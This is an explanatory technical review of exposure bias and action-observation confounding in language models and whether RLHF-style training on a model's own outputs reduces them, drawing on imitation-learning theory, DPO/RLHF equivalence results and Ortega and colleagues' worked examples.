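# Exposure bias and confounding in language models fine-tuned with human feedback

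## How chat models are trained, and the two problems at issue

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models given several further rounds of training. Most of that training uses text written by others, but in use the model continues its own text. This difference causes two separate problems. The first, exposure bias, is that the model has had little or no training in continuing from its own output, including its mistakes. The second, action–observation confounding, is that the model treats its own guesses as evidence, as if someone who knew the facts had written them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first widely used chat assistants, trains the model on its own text, so it might help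 with either problem.

### Predicting the next token

The probability of a whole text splits into a chain of probabilities for single tokens. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The identity holds for any probability distribution, so a model that can supply each factor can score or write text of any length. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.2 after "The cat". The three-word text then has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001.

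Training raises that number for real texts. The usual objective is to minimise the log-loss, which is the sum over all positions of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over the training texts (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the example, "cat" adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the sum, and "sat" adds about 1.6. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds zero.

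During training, the context is always the real text. If the model puts most of its probability on "dog" where the author wrote "cat", the loss goes up, but the next prediction still starts from "The cat". This procedure is called teacher forcing, which Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, trace to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. When the finished model writes, the software instead draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. After a few hundred steps, most of the context may be text the model generated.

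### From base model to chat model

Developers first pretrain a model by running teacher forcing over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Lambert gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to mention a deadline in an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Throughout pretraining, a model conditions on other authors' writing.

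Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer users. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but on example conversations, with special markers between the user's turns and the assistant's. Trainers usually leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model learns to produce replies rather than queries. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose three-step recipe became the standard account of RLHF, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly the output of other models such as GPT-4o. In both cases, SFT is still teacher forcing, because the model learns to predict each token of a reply from earlier tokens that a person or another model wrote.

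Next, developers collect preferences. Typically the fine-tuned model writes two answers to one prompt and a person marks the better one, often on a graded scale that the developers later reduce to a winner and a loser. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the label can be useful even when every answer in the comparison is wrong, because it records only which answer the rater thought was better. The chat model's parameters do not change at this stage, but the model has now written, from its own context, some of the text that later training will use.

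Those comparisons train a second network, the reward model. It reads a prompt x and a complete answer y and outputs one score, r(x, y). For a pair with chosen answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂ the standard loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score gap of 2 in favour of the chosen answer amounts to a predicted probability of about 0.88 that a person would choose it. The reward model conditions on whole answers from chat models. It writes nothing itself, so for the reward model the issue of continuing its own text does not arise.

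Reinforcement learning follows. The chat model, now under the name of policy and the symbol π, receives a prompt, writes a full answer by sampling, and gets a score from the reward model. The algorithm then shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts x and over answers y that π itself writes. In words: the average score, minus a charge for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the SFT model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. It is the average, again over answers from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). Take an answer that scores 2.0, to which the current model gives a log-probability of −40 and the reference model −45. With β = 0.1 the charge is 0.1 × 5, and the answer is worth 1.5 on balance.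 A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. A small one gives it more room to chase the score, including whatever the reward model has got wrong.

Both terms average over the model's own answers, in which each token follows tokens the model has just written. This is the only stage of the InstructGPT recipe in which the model learns from contexts like those that arise in use. These contexts still differ from real conversations, where the user replies to the model's answer. In the standard set-up, the episode ends with the answer, the prompt comes from a fixed collection, and nothing the model writes affects the next prompt.

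Strictly, training is on-policy when the text comes from the model in its current state, and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else. People who work with preference data often also call training on-policy when the text comes from an earlier checkpoint or a closely related model. This looser usage hides a difference that matters here, because an earlier checkpoint's answers may contain different mistakes from those the current model makes.

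Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common off-policy alternative to the reinforcement learning stage. It needs no separate reward model. From a stored pair of answers it computes how far the current model has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference model, does the same for the rejected answer, and adjusts the parameters to widen the gap:

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))])

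Each of these probabilities is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the stored text before it. DPO therefore uses the same kind of contexts as teacher forcing, except that half of the answers are examples of what to avoid. How closely the stored text resembles the model's own output depends on where it came from. The Tülu 3 developers included some completions from the model being trained. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two later open models, Lambert reports that the chosen answers came from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one, so none came from the model being trained. He gives training on other models' text as one of the two main reasons DPO tends to do slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Online versions of DPO sample new answers from the current model, which brings them closer to on-policy training.

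Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers keeps the on-policy loop but replaces the reward model with a program. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code, and the result is the reward. As in RLHF, the model conditions on its own text, but often over a much longer stretch, because reasoning models write out long working before they answer. For DeepSeek R1, which popularised the method, this stage took 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. That share has since grown. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, add on-policy distillation, in which the model writes and a teacher model supplies the target for each token. Released chat models are usually trained with several of these methods in sequence, so the label "RLHF-trained" doesn't specify how much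 of the training used the model's own text.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the human-written contexts a model trains on and the contexts it writes itself in use. (If the training answers come from another model, the mismatch is with that model's text.) A model can learn to predict the next token reliably after correct text and still get no training in how to recover from its own mistakes. Arora and colleagues describe how one bad token makes the context unfamiliar, the model handles unfamiliar contexts less well, and the errors accumulate. Researchers have disputed for years how much this happens in practice.

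The singer struggles because she lacks skill in situations she hasn't practised, and better skill removes the problem. No information is hidden from her, and she can struggle even with the full score in her hand.

### Action–observation confounding

The second problem is confounding. A confounder is a hidden common cause that makes two things go together even if neither causes the other. For example, taller children read better because older children are both taller and better readers (Esanu, 2024, *Scrutinizing the foundations*).

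*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food chatbot what is on the menu. The chatbot answers that it is cheeseburgers. The customer replies that it is tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When asked again, it goes back to cheeseburgers.

An employee who writes "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" has usually looked at the menu. The menu is a confounder because it determines both what the employee writes and what the customer can order. A model trained on transcripts of such employees, without the menus, correctly learns that the sentence is strong evidence that cheeseburgers are available. In use, the model has no menu either, so it samples the sentence as a guess. The guess then remains in the context, where it looks the same as an informed statement.

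Suppose half of all restaurants serve cheeseburgers and half serve tacos, and employees always tell the truth. If an employee says "cheeseburgers", the probability that the restaurant serves them is 1. If a coin toss picks the word, the probability stays at ½, because the toss doesn't depend on the menu. In causal theory, the second case is an intervention, written do(a), where the word a is set independently of its usual causes and so carries no information about them. If a is "cheeseburgers" and o is the event that the customer can actually order one, P(o | a) is 1 and P(o | do(a)) is ½. The model's own words are interventions, so the second probability is the right one for them, but ordinary next-token prediction gives the first. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting false belief an auto-suggestive delusion. The user's words, by contrast, are evidence, because they come from outside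 the model.

### Why they are two problems and not one

Exposure bias and auto-suggestive delusions can look identical from the outside, because in both an early wrong token is followed by text that builds on it. Esanu remarks that other writers usually equate the two. But a perfect predictor, a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies of human text in every context, would have only one of the two problems.

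Text sampled from such a model has the same distribution as human text, provided that the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged rather than always taking the most likely token. The contexts during generation then match those in training, so exposure bias disappears. Arora and colleagues reach the same result by showing that the maximum error that can accumulate over an answer is proportional to the model's average error per token on human-written contexts. A model with no error on those contexts therefore accumulates none. More data and larger models reduce that average, so they counteract exposure bias even without a change in method.

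Even a perfect predictor is confounded. At a taco stand, with no menu in its context, it says "cheeseburgers" half the time and then continues as confidently as an employee who had checked the menu. The resulting transcript matches how employees talk, but it describes a different restaurant. Ortega and colleagues contrast plain imitation with DAgger, a training method in which an expert demonstrates what to do in situations that the learner's own behaviour has brought about. When no fact is hidden, DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the learner's predictions become exact. When a fact is hidden, the bias of plain imitation remains however powerful the model is. More transcripts of the same kind don't remove it, because the employees in them all know their menus. Access to the hidden fact does help. With the menu in the prompt, P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal.

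A third problem, feedback-data confounding, occurs when a hidden factor affects which answers people rate or how they rate them. For instance, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that preference labels may reflect the rater's own state, such as distress during the work, as well as the answers. Feedback-data confounding distorts what the reward model learns about people's preferences. The other two problems, exposure bias and action–observation confounding, concern a model that continues its own text, and can occur even with flawless ratings or none at all.

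### The dispute

Esanu, writing about ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, holds that RLHF reduces exposure bias but does not address the underlying confounding, so auto-suggestive delusions persist. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, agree that a larger model or more of the same data will not remove the delusions, but they argue that further training on the model's own outputs can, and they name RLHF as a process that often does so. They expect this training to cure a second flaw too, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model chooses its present step as if a less competent agent would choose the later ones. This flaw is distinct from exposure bias, but training on the model's own outputs also supplies the contexts whose absence defines exposure bias, so their view gives reason to expect both exposure bias and the confounding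 to recede. The two sides therefore differ over whether such training is enough to teach a model that its own words are not evidence.

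## Theory: why errors should accumulate, and what training on one's own outputs changes

Most of the theory behind exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Researchers developed it for robots and cars, but it also applies to text. The context is the situation, the next token is the action, and the people who wrote the training text are the expert. Teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning, or learning to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert faced. The basic results concern how the total error grows with the number of steps, T.

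### Where the square comes from

Suppose that a learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured on the expert's own contexts. Suppose also that each wrong step costs at most 1. Until the learner makes its first mistake, its context is one the expert could have produced, so the chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε. After that mistake the learner is in contexts that its training never covered, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step t can therefore spoil T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the places where it could fall gives

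extra cost ≤ ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

which is of order T²ε. One factor of T counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can spoil. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as T²ε, which also covers error rates that vary from step to step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner that always sees the expert's contexts makes 0.1 mistakes on average. Left to continue from its own output, it could make about 5.

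Simple tasks come close to this worst case. Imagine that the right action is always to repeat the previous symbol, a 0 or a 1, and that the learner miscopies with probability 0.001. When it reads its own output, it goes on copying a wrong symbol until a second slip happens to flip it back. Over 100 symbols the expected number of wrong ones is about 4.7. Ross and colleagues quote the general formula, from a 2006 result by Kääriäinen:

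T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For small ε this grows in proportion to T²ε, so no cleverer proof can improve on the square for behaviour cloning in general.

### DAgger and the linear bound

If ε is instead measured on the contexts that the learner reaches by itself, the expected number of mistakes is Tε. To bound the cost of those mistakes, Ross and colleagues consider letting the learner act for the first t steps and the expert act for the rest. Increasing t by one changes who acts at a single step. The cost can rise only if the two would have acted differently at that step, and then by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total when the expert acts at every later step. Going from t = 0 to t = T takes T such changes, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

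The bound is therefore linear in T only if u stays small. If an expert driver can steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is a small constant. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. Text has both kinds of mistake. A good writer can work around an odd word in a story, but a wrong digit in a calculation can ruin the result unless the writer can go back and correct it.

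DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) trains a learner to have a low error rate on its own contexts. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then acts, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The learner retrains on all the data gathered so far, and the cycle repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one version of the learner has an extra cost of at most uTε′ plus a constant. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and on playing Super Mario Bros., and it beat earlier methods on both.

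In this guarantee, ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, including those the learner's mistakes led to. If those situations are harder than the expert's, or the model is too small to learn both, ε′ can be well above the ε of behaviour cloning. The improvement from T² to T is therefore smaller than it looks when both formulas use the same error rate.

### LeCun's argument that long answers must fail

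Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a simpler and more pessimistic argument about language models. If each token has probability e of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") quotes the posts in which he made this argument. He granted in them that training can reduce e, but held that it cannot remove the problem. He was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

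The length at which success falls to one half is ln 0.5 / ln p, which gives these figures:

| Chance that a token is right (p) | Success over 100 tokens | Success over 1,000 tokens | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, but that it is an open question whether trained systems meet its two assumptions. These are that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that no error can be undone.

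In a 2024 interview, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The assumption greatly affects predicted accuracy. Suppose that the error rate averages 1% per token, but that all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of questions, where the rate is 10%. The model then gets almost every 100-token answer wrong on the hard questions and none wrong on the others, so about 90% of its answers are correct, whereas the formula gives 37%. Longer answers would barely reduce accuracy further.

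The assumption that errors are permanent is partly a matter of definition. If a model writes a wrong figure and then corrects it, the text could still have ended correctly all along. So e has to be the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, which may be far below the overall mistake rate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* makes the same point about models that reason in writing, saying that the chance of a wrong answer can rise during the working and then fall again. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 per step, it is on a wrong track about 9% of the time in the long run. Without recovery, its chance of still being right after 1,000 steps is the 0.004% in the table.

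The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This horizon doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and reported rapid improvement on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons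 themselves. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These results are consistent with the formula, under which the 50% length is about 0.69/e, so each doubling of the horizon only requires e to halve. But they count heavily against the conclusion that long tasks are out of reach, because e has evidently been falling fast. The size of e also suggests that recovery matters. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take it 200,000 tokens, e is about 3.5 in a million. That is hard to believe as the rate of all mistakes but easier to believe as the rate of unrepaired ones, since a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

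If so, progress should be slower on tasks where nothing signals a mistake. Newsroom America's description of METR's update offers some evidence of this. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But reinforcement learning is also easier to apply where a program can check the answer, which would produce the same pattern even if models recovered from mistakes equally well on both kinds of task.

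### When teacher forcing should be enough

Several theorists dispute the premise that training on true contexts is a defect. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that training a model to make real texts as probable as possible requires conditioning on real text, because a text's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. A model with enough capacity can match the training distribution this way.

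Schmidt argues that the remaining problem is generalisation, meaning performance on text outside the training set. On this account, exposure bias is a failure to generalise by some standard other than likelihood, usually an unstated one. Likelihood on a test set is a poor guide to the quality of generated text, because giving probability to any sentence outside the test set lowers the score, whether the sentence is sensible or malformed. When methods that mix the model's own words into training do help, Schmidt attributes this to regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training set too closely. In support, Schmidt notes that these methods also tend to improve likelihood on held-out text. This account weakens the evidence for exposure bias as a separate defect, but it also gives a reason to use reinforcement learning, since a reward can express the standard that likelihood leaves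 out.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, take on the T² bound directly. They prove that behaviour cloning can have an error that does not depend on length at all, provided that four conditions hold:

- The expert's behaviour is among those the model can represent.
- Training minimises the log-loss, as language-model training does.
- The same parameters serve at every step, as in a transformer (the standard design for language models), so that the set of candidate models does not grow with the length of the text.
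- The total reward for an answer lies between 0 and a fixed ceiling R, however long the answer is.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2M/δ) / N

where N is the number of demonstrations, M the number of candidate models and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. T does not appear. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound, and texts of twice the length leave it unchanged.

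This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which added T separate errors to put the chance of any mistake along the expert's path at up to Tε. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The log-losses of a text's tokens add up to the log-loss of the whole text, so training already fits the distribution of whole texts, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The learner and the expert produce identical text until they first disagree, so a disagreement is equally likely whichever of them is writing. That removes one factor of T. The ceiling on the reward removes the other, because a text that goes wrong can lose at most R. If every step earns its own reward, so that R = T, one factor returns and the bound is linear in T, which researchers had thought possible only with methods like DAgger.

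Human writers can continue the same text in different ways. When the expert varies like this, the main term in the error bound shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. The bound still does not depend on the text's length, T, if the total reward has a fixed ceiling. If every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², and in the worst case even a learner that can consult the expert during training cannot avoid this.

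Under these conditions, training on the learner's own contexts does not in general slow the growth of error with length. Foster and colleagues construct tasks where it helps for other reasons. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second move. A learner that practises from its own first moves can learn the correction without learning to copy the expert's first move. In another, the learner is told how bad each action would be, and can use this information only by acting for itself. They call the examples somewhat contrived, but the second resembles RLHF, where the model also receives a value for what it did.

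In experiments by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator's error did not grow significantly as episodes got longer. Error did rise with length in a small language task, where the model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute this rise to the expert having to become more complex to handle longer strings, which meant that the set of candidate models had to grow as well.

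Real language models most obviously break the condition that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour. A network of fixed size cannot reproduce everything about how people write, and a small model cannot fully copy a large one. The condition can also fail when the expert acts on information hidden from the learner. Statisticians call such failures misspecification, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies.

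Let m be the best available model's error over whole texts, measured by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token training with log-loss can pick a model whose error is of order mT for texts of T tokens, even with unlimited data. Ignoring constant factors, if m is 0.001, the chosen model's error could be around 0.1 for texts of 100 tokens, and by 1,000 tokens its output could have little to do with the expert's. One cause is that log-loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives to an observed text approaches zero. A model that copies the expert almost perfectly but gives zero probability to one rare sentence has infinite loss once that sentence appears, so training picks a model that is mediocre everywhere. The dependence on length disappears if some available model is close to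 the expert by a stricter measure, which rules out near-zero probabilities for things the expert does.

The data contain enough information to avoid the factor of T. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares candidate models on whole texts and keeps the error within a constant multiple of m, but the calculation is impractical for large models. They also prove that no method that adds up losses token by token can avoid the factor of T in general, including some methods that train on the learner's own contexts, such as a forerunner of DAgger. The example behind the proof weakens this result a good deal, because m is 2 to the power −T, so T times m is still a minute error for long texts. The proof establishes a limit on the ratio between the two errors, but not how large the damage is in a realistic case.

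The quadratic bound is therefore a worst case that language models need not reach. Error should depend on length to the extent that the model cannot represent its expert, but the strength of that dependence in practice has to be measured.

### The case that RLHF reduces exposure bias

RLHF samples answers from the model and trains on them, so it seems an obvious remedy for exposure bias. Ran Wei's *Why RLHF* (2024) argues for this using inverse reinforcement learning, an older method of imitation. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available, instead of copying the expert's actions. It lets the learner act, compares the result with the expert's behaviour, and lowers the reward wherever the learner strays from it, so the learner gets feedback in situations that no demonstration covered.

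According to Wei, SFT cannot correct exposure bias or outperform its training data. Inverse reinforcement learning can correct exposure bias, but it aims only to match the expert. RLHF can both correct exposure bias and outperform its data, because its reward comes from people's judgements between answers, and people can recognise answers that are better than any they could write. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) makes a similar argument and attributes RLHF's advantage over SFT to less compounding error.

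Wei goes further and suggests that much of RLHF's benefit may come merely from reducing exposure bias. To outperform the demonstrations, RLHF needs an accurate reward model and demonstrations with room for improvement, and Wei doubts that either is common. Wei's evidence is a chart from Meta's Llama 2 paper, in which the SFT model's answers earn rewards close to those of the RLHF models and far above those of a model without the same fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because the SFT model learned by teacher forcing alone. If it nearly matches the RLHF models, one could equally conclude that exposure bias lowered its rewards only slightly.

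The argument also depends on the reward model scoring answers correctly. In DAgger, an expert supplies the correct action at every step the learner reached, whereas in RLHF the model usually gets one score for the whole answer. As training moves the chat model away from the answers that people compared, the reward model has to judge text unlike what it learned from, so part of the mismatch moves from the chat model to the reward model. Developers can collect new comparisons on recent output and retrain, which Wei says the Llama 2 team did about every week.

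### When training on one's own outputs should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, object to the idea that RLHF works by teaching a model to recover from its mistakes. A language model can only add tokens, so it cannot undo a wrong word the way a driver can steer back onto the road. There may therefore be nothing to learn about recovery unless the model can backtrack. This objection is persuasive for a short summary that a reader judges as a whole. It is weaker for a model that reasons at length and is graded on its final answer, because that model can write that an earlier step was wrong and start again.

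Their other objection is that reinforcement learning adds no information about people's preferences. Only the reward model scores the answers that the chat model writes during this training, so they bring no new human judgements. By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. Whatever RLHF learns about people's preferences was therefore already in the human comparisons, where an offline method such as DPO could have found it.

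Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward to the comparisons and then finding the best model for that reward gives the same result as fitting the model to the comparisons directly. Any model defines a reward, which is the log-probability it gives each answer. If the objective also favours variety, any reward r defines a best model, which gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. If one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, the best model makes it e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and that the reward model and the chat model can express exactly the same set of rewards. With a KL penalty towards a reference model, RLHF matches DPO, on the further condition that the chat model can represent the optimum. The equivalence does not depend on the number of comparisons or the range of answers they cover.

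Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A method called SPIN trains the model to prefer each demonstration to an answer it has just written itself, but in a simple version of SPIN, the average update is identical to that of ordinary SFT. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing all of its answers down equally, each as often as it occurs, changes nothing on average. Sampling from the model has an effect only when something distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones.

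The equivalence fails in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise online posts. They compared an offline arm with an online arm, using DPO for both so that only the data differed. The offline arm used the stored human comparisons. In the online arm, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The reward model was trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. The share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred was still higher for the online arm, by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of training data.

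Further tests gave evidence against several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped, which is evidence against extra samples making the optimisation easier. Both arms had the same penalty for leaving the reference model, so a difference in that penalty cannot explain the gap. An online round still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single narrow source, so the reward model's advantage did not come from more varied data.

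The explanation that survived is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for good summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among models that do well by some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all possible models. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the chat model picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size. The theory also predicts that the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. When Swamy and colleagues tested this, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point with two-word summaries, and disappeared with a reward that counted how many words matched a particular reference summary, in order.

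The word-matching test is stronger evidence about exposure bias than the two-word test. Errors have almost no room to accumulate in a two-word summary, so RLHF's advantage should shrink there even if it comes from reducing exposure bias. The word-matching test did not rely on cutting the summaries to two words, and the model still trained on its own output, yet it gained nothing over DPO. Training on its own output was evidently not enough by itself. The result doesn't show that such training is useless, because a reward model can hardly predict the wording of a reference summary it has never seen, and a model can learn little from its mistakes when the rewards are inaccurate.

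## Theory: when a model takes its own words as evidence

When an expert acts on a fact the learner cannot see, the learner has to guess, which already makes it perform worse. If it then treats its guess as evidence about that fact, it makes a second mistake. Ortega and colleagues derive this mistake from the rules of probability and describe a form of training that prevents it. They do not measure it in any language model, so their work does not show how much it affects real models.

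### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The variable θ is the number of the box with the prize, a is the number of the box that somebody opens, and o is what they find. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. Recordings of the expert show only a and o, so half of them read "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize".

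A model trained on these recordings learns two things, both correct. Before the expert acts, each box has probability ½. Once the expert has opened box 1, the prize is certain, because the expert opens box 1 only when θ = 1:

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

where Σ adds up over the two values of θ. As a predictor of the expert, the model is perfect.

Now the model has to choose. It draws a box from its own prediction of the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose the coin picks box 1. The context now contains "box 1", just as it would if the expert had opened it, so the model gives the prize a probability of 1. It would have done the same for box 2. But a coin toss has no connection with where the prize is, so the belief about θ should stay where it was:

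P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

The only change is that P(θ) replaces P(θ | a). The choice of box still affects what happens next, since opening box 1 reveals its contents, but the choice itself gives no information about what was in the boxes beforehand.

Once the box is open, its contents are evidence too. The belief about θ after both the action and the observation is, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

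Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Treating the choice a as evidence about θ introduces the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose a. That factor belongs in the calculation when such an expert made the choice. When the model chose a without knowing θ, the choice was equally likely under every θ, so the factor cancels.

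Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The intervening formula gives probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. The conditioning formula gives both boxes probability 0, because the frog rules out θ = 1 and the expert's perfect record rules out θ = 2. The expert never found a frog, so the recordings contain no examples of what comes next, and exposure bias adds to the delusion.

Standard reinforcement learning theory avoids the error because its formulas treat each action as an input chosen from outside the model and never assign it a probability given θ. The error arises when the same model predicts both actions and observations, as a language model does.

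### Five arms and a noisy expert

The prize-or-frog problem has only one step, and its expert is never wrong. Ortega and colleagues drop both simplifications in a second example, a five-armed bandit (a slot machine with five levers, or "arms"). One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the other four with probability 0.25 each. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator sees every pull and payout, but not which arm is best. Any sequence of pulls and payouts can occur in the expert's recordings, so a perfect predictor has a correct prediction for every context it might reach. If it still does badly, the reason can't be that the contexts are unfamiliar.

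Suppose the imitator starts by pulling arm 3 and gets nothing. The two formulas then give these beliefs about which arm is best:

| Best arm | Conditioning | Belief | Intervening | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030 | 0.33 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.077 |
| Each other arm | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.17 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.23 |

The belief in arm 3 starts at 0.20. After a failure, conditioning raises it to 0.33, and intervening lowers it to 0.077. An imitator that follows the expert's habits under these beliefs pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.27 if it conditions and 0.14 if it intervenes.

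When the imitator conditions on its own actions, each pull multiplies by 6 the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any particular other arm, is the best, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any particular other one. A missing payout divides those odds by only 3, so a failed pull doubles them. After five failures in a row on arm 3, the conditioning imitator assigns a probability of 0.89 to arm 3 being the best, while the intervening imitator assigns 0.001.

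Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty pulls for each formula, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one conditioning run, the imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although the run produced only five payouts. In another it pulled arm 2 fourteen times. In the third it happened to settle on arm 1 after trying only arms 1 and 2. The intervening imitator switched between arms more at first. Over the last ten pulls of each run, arm 1 accounted for 25 of 30 pulls under intervention and 10 of 30 under conditioning, all ten in the third run. The intervening imitator in effect draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if it were true. This strategy, known as Thompson sampling, converges on the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

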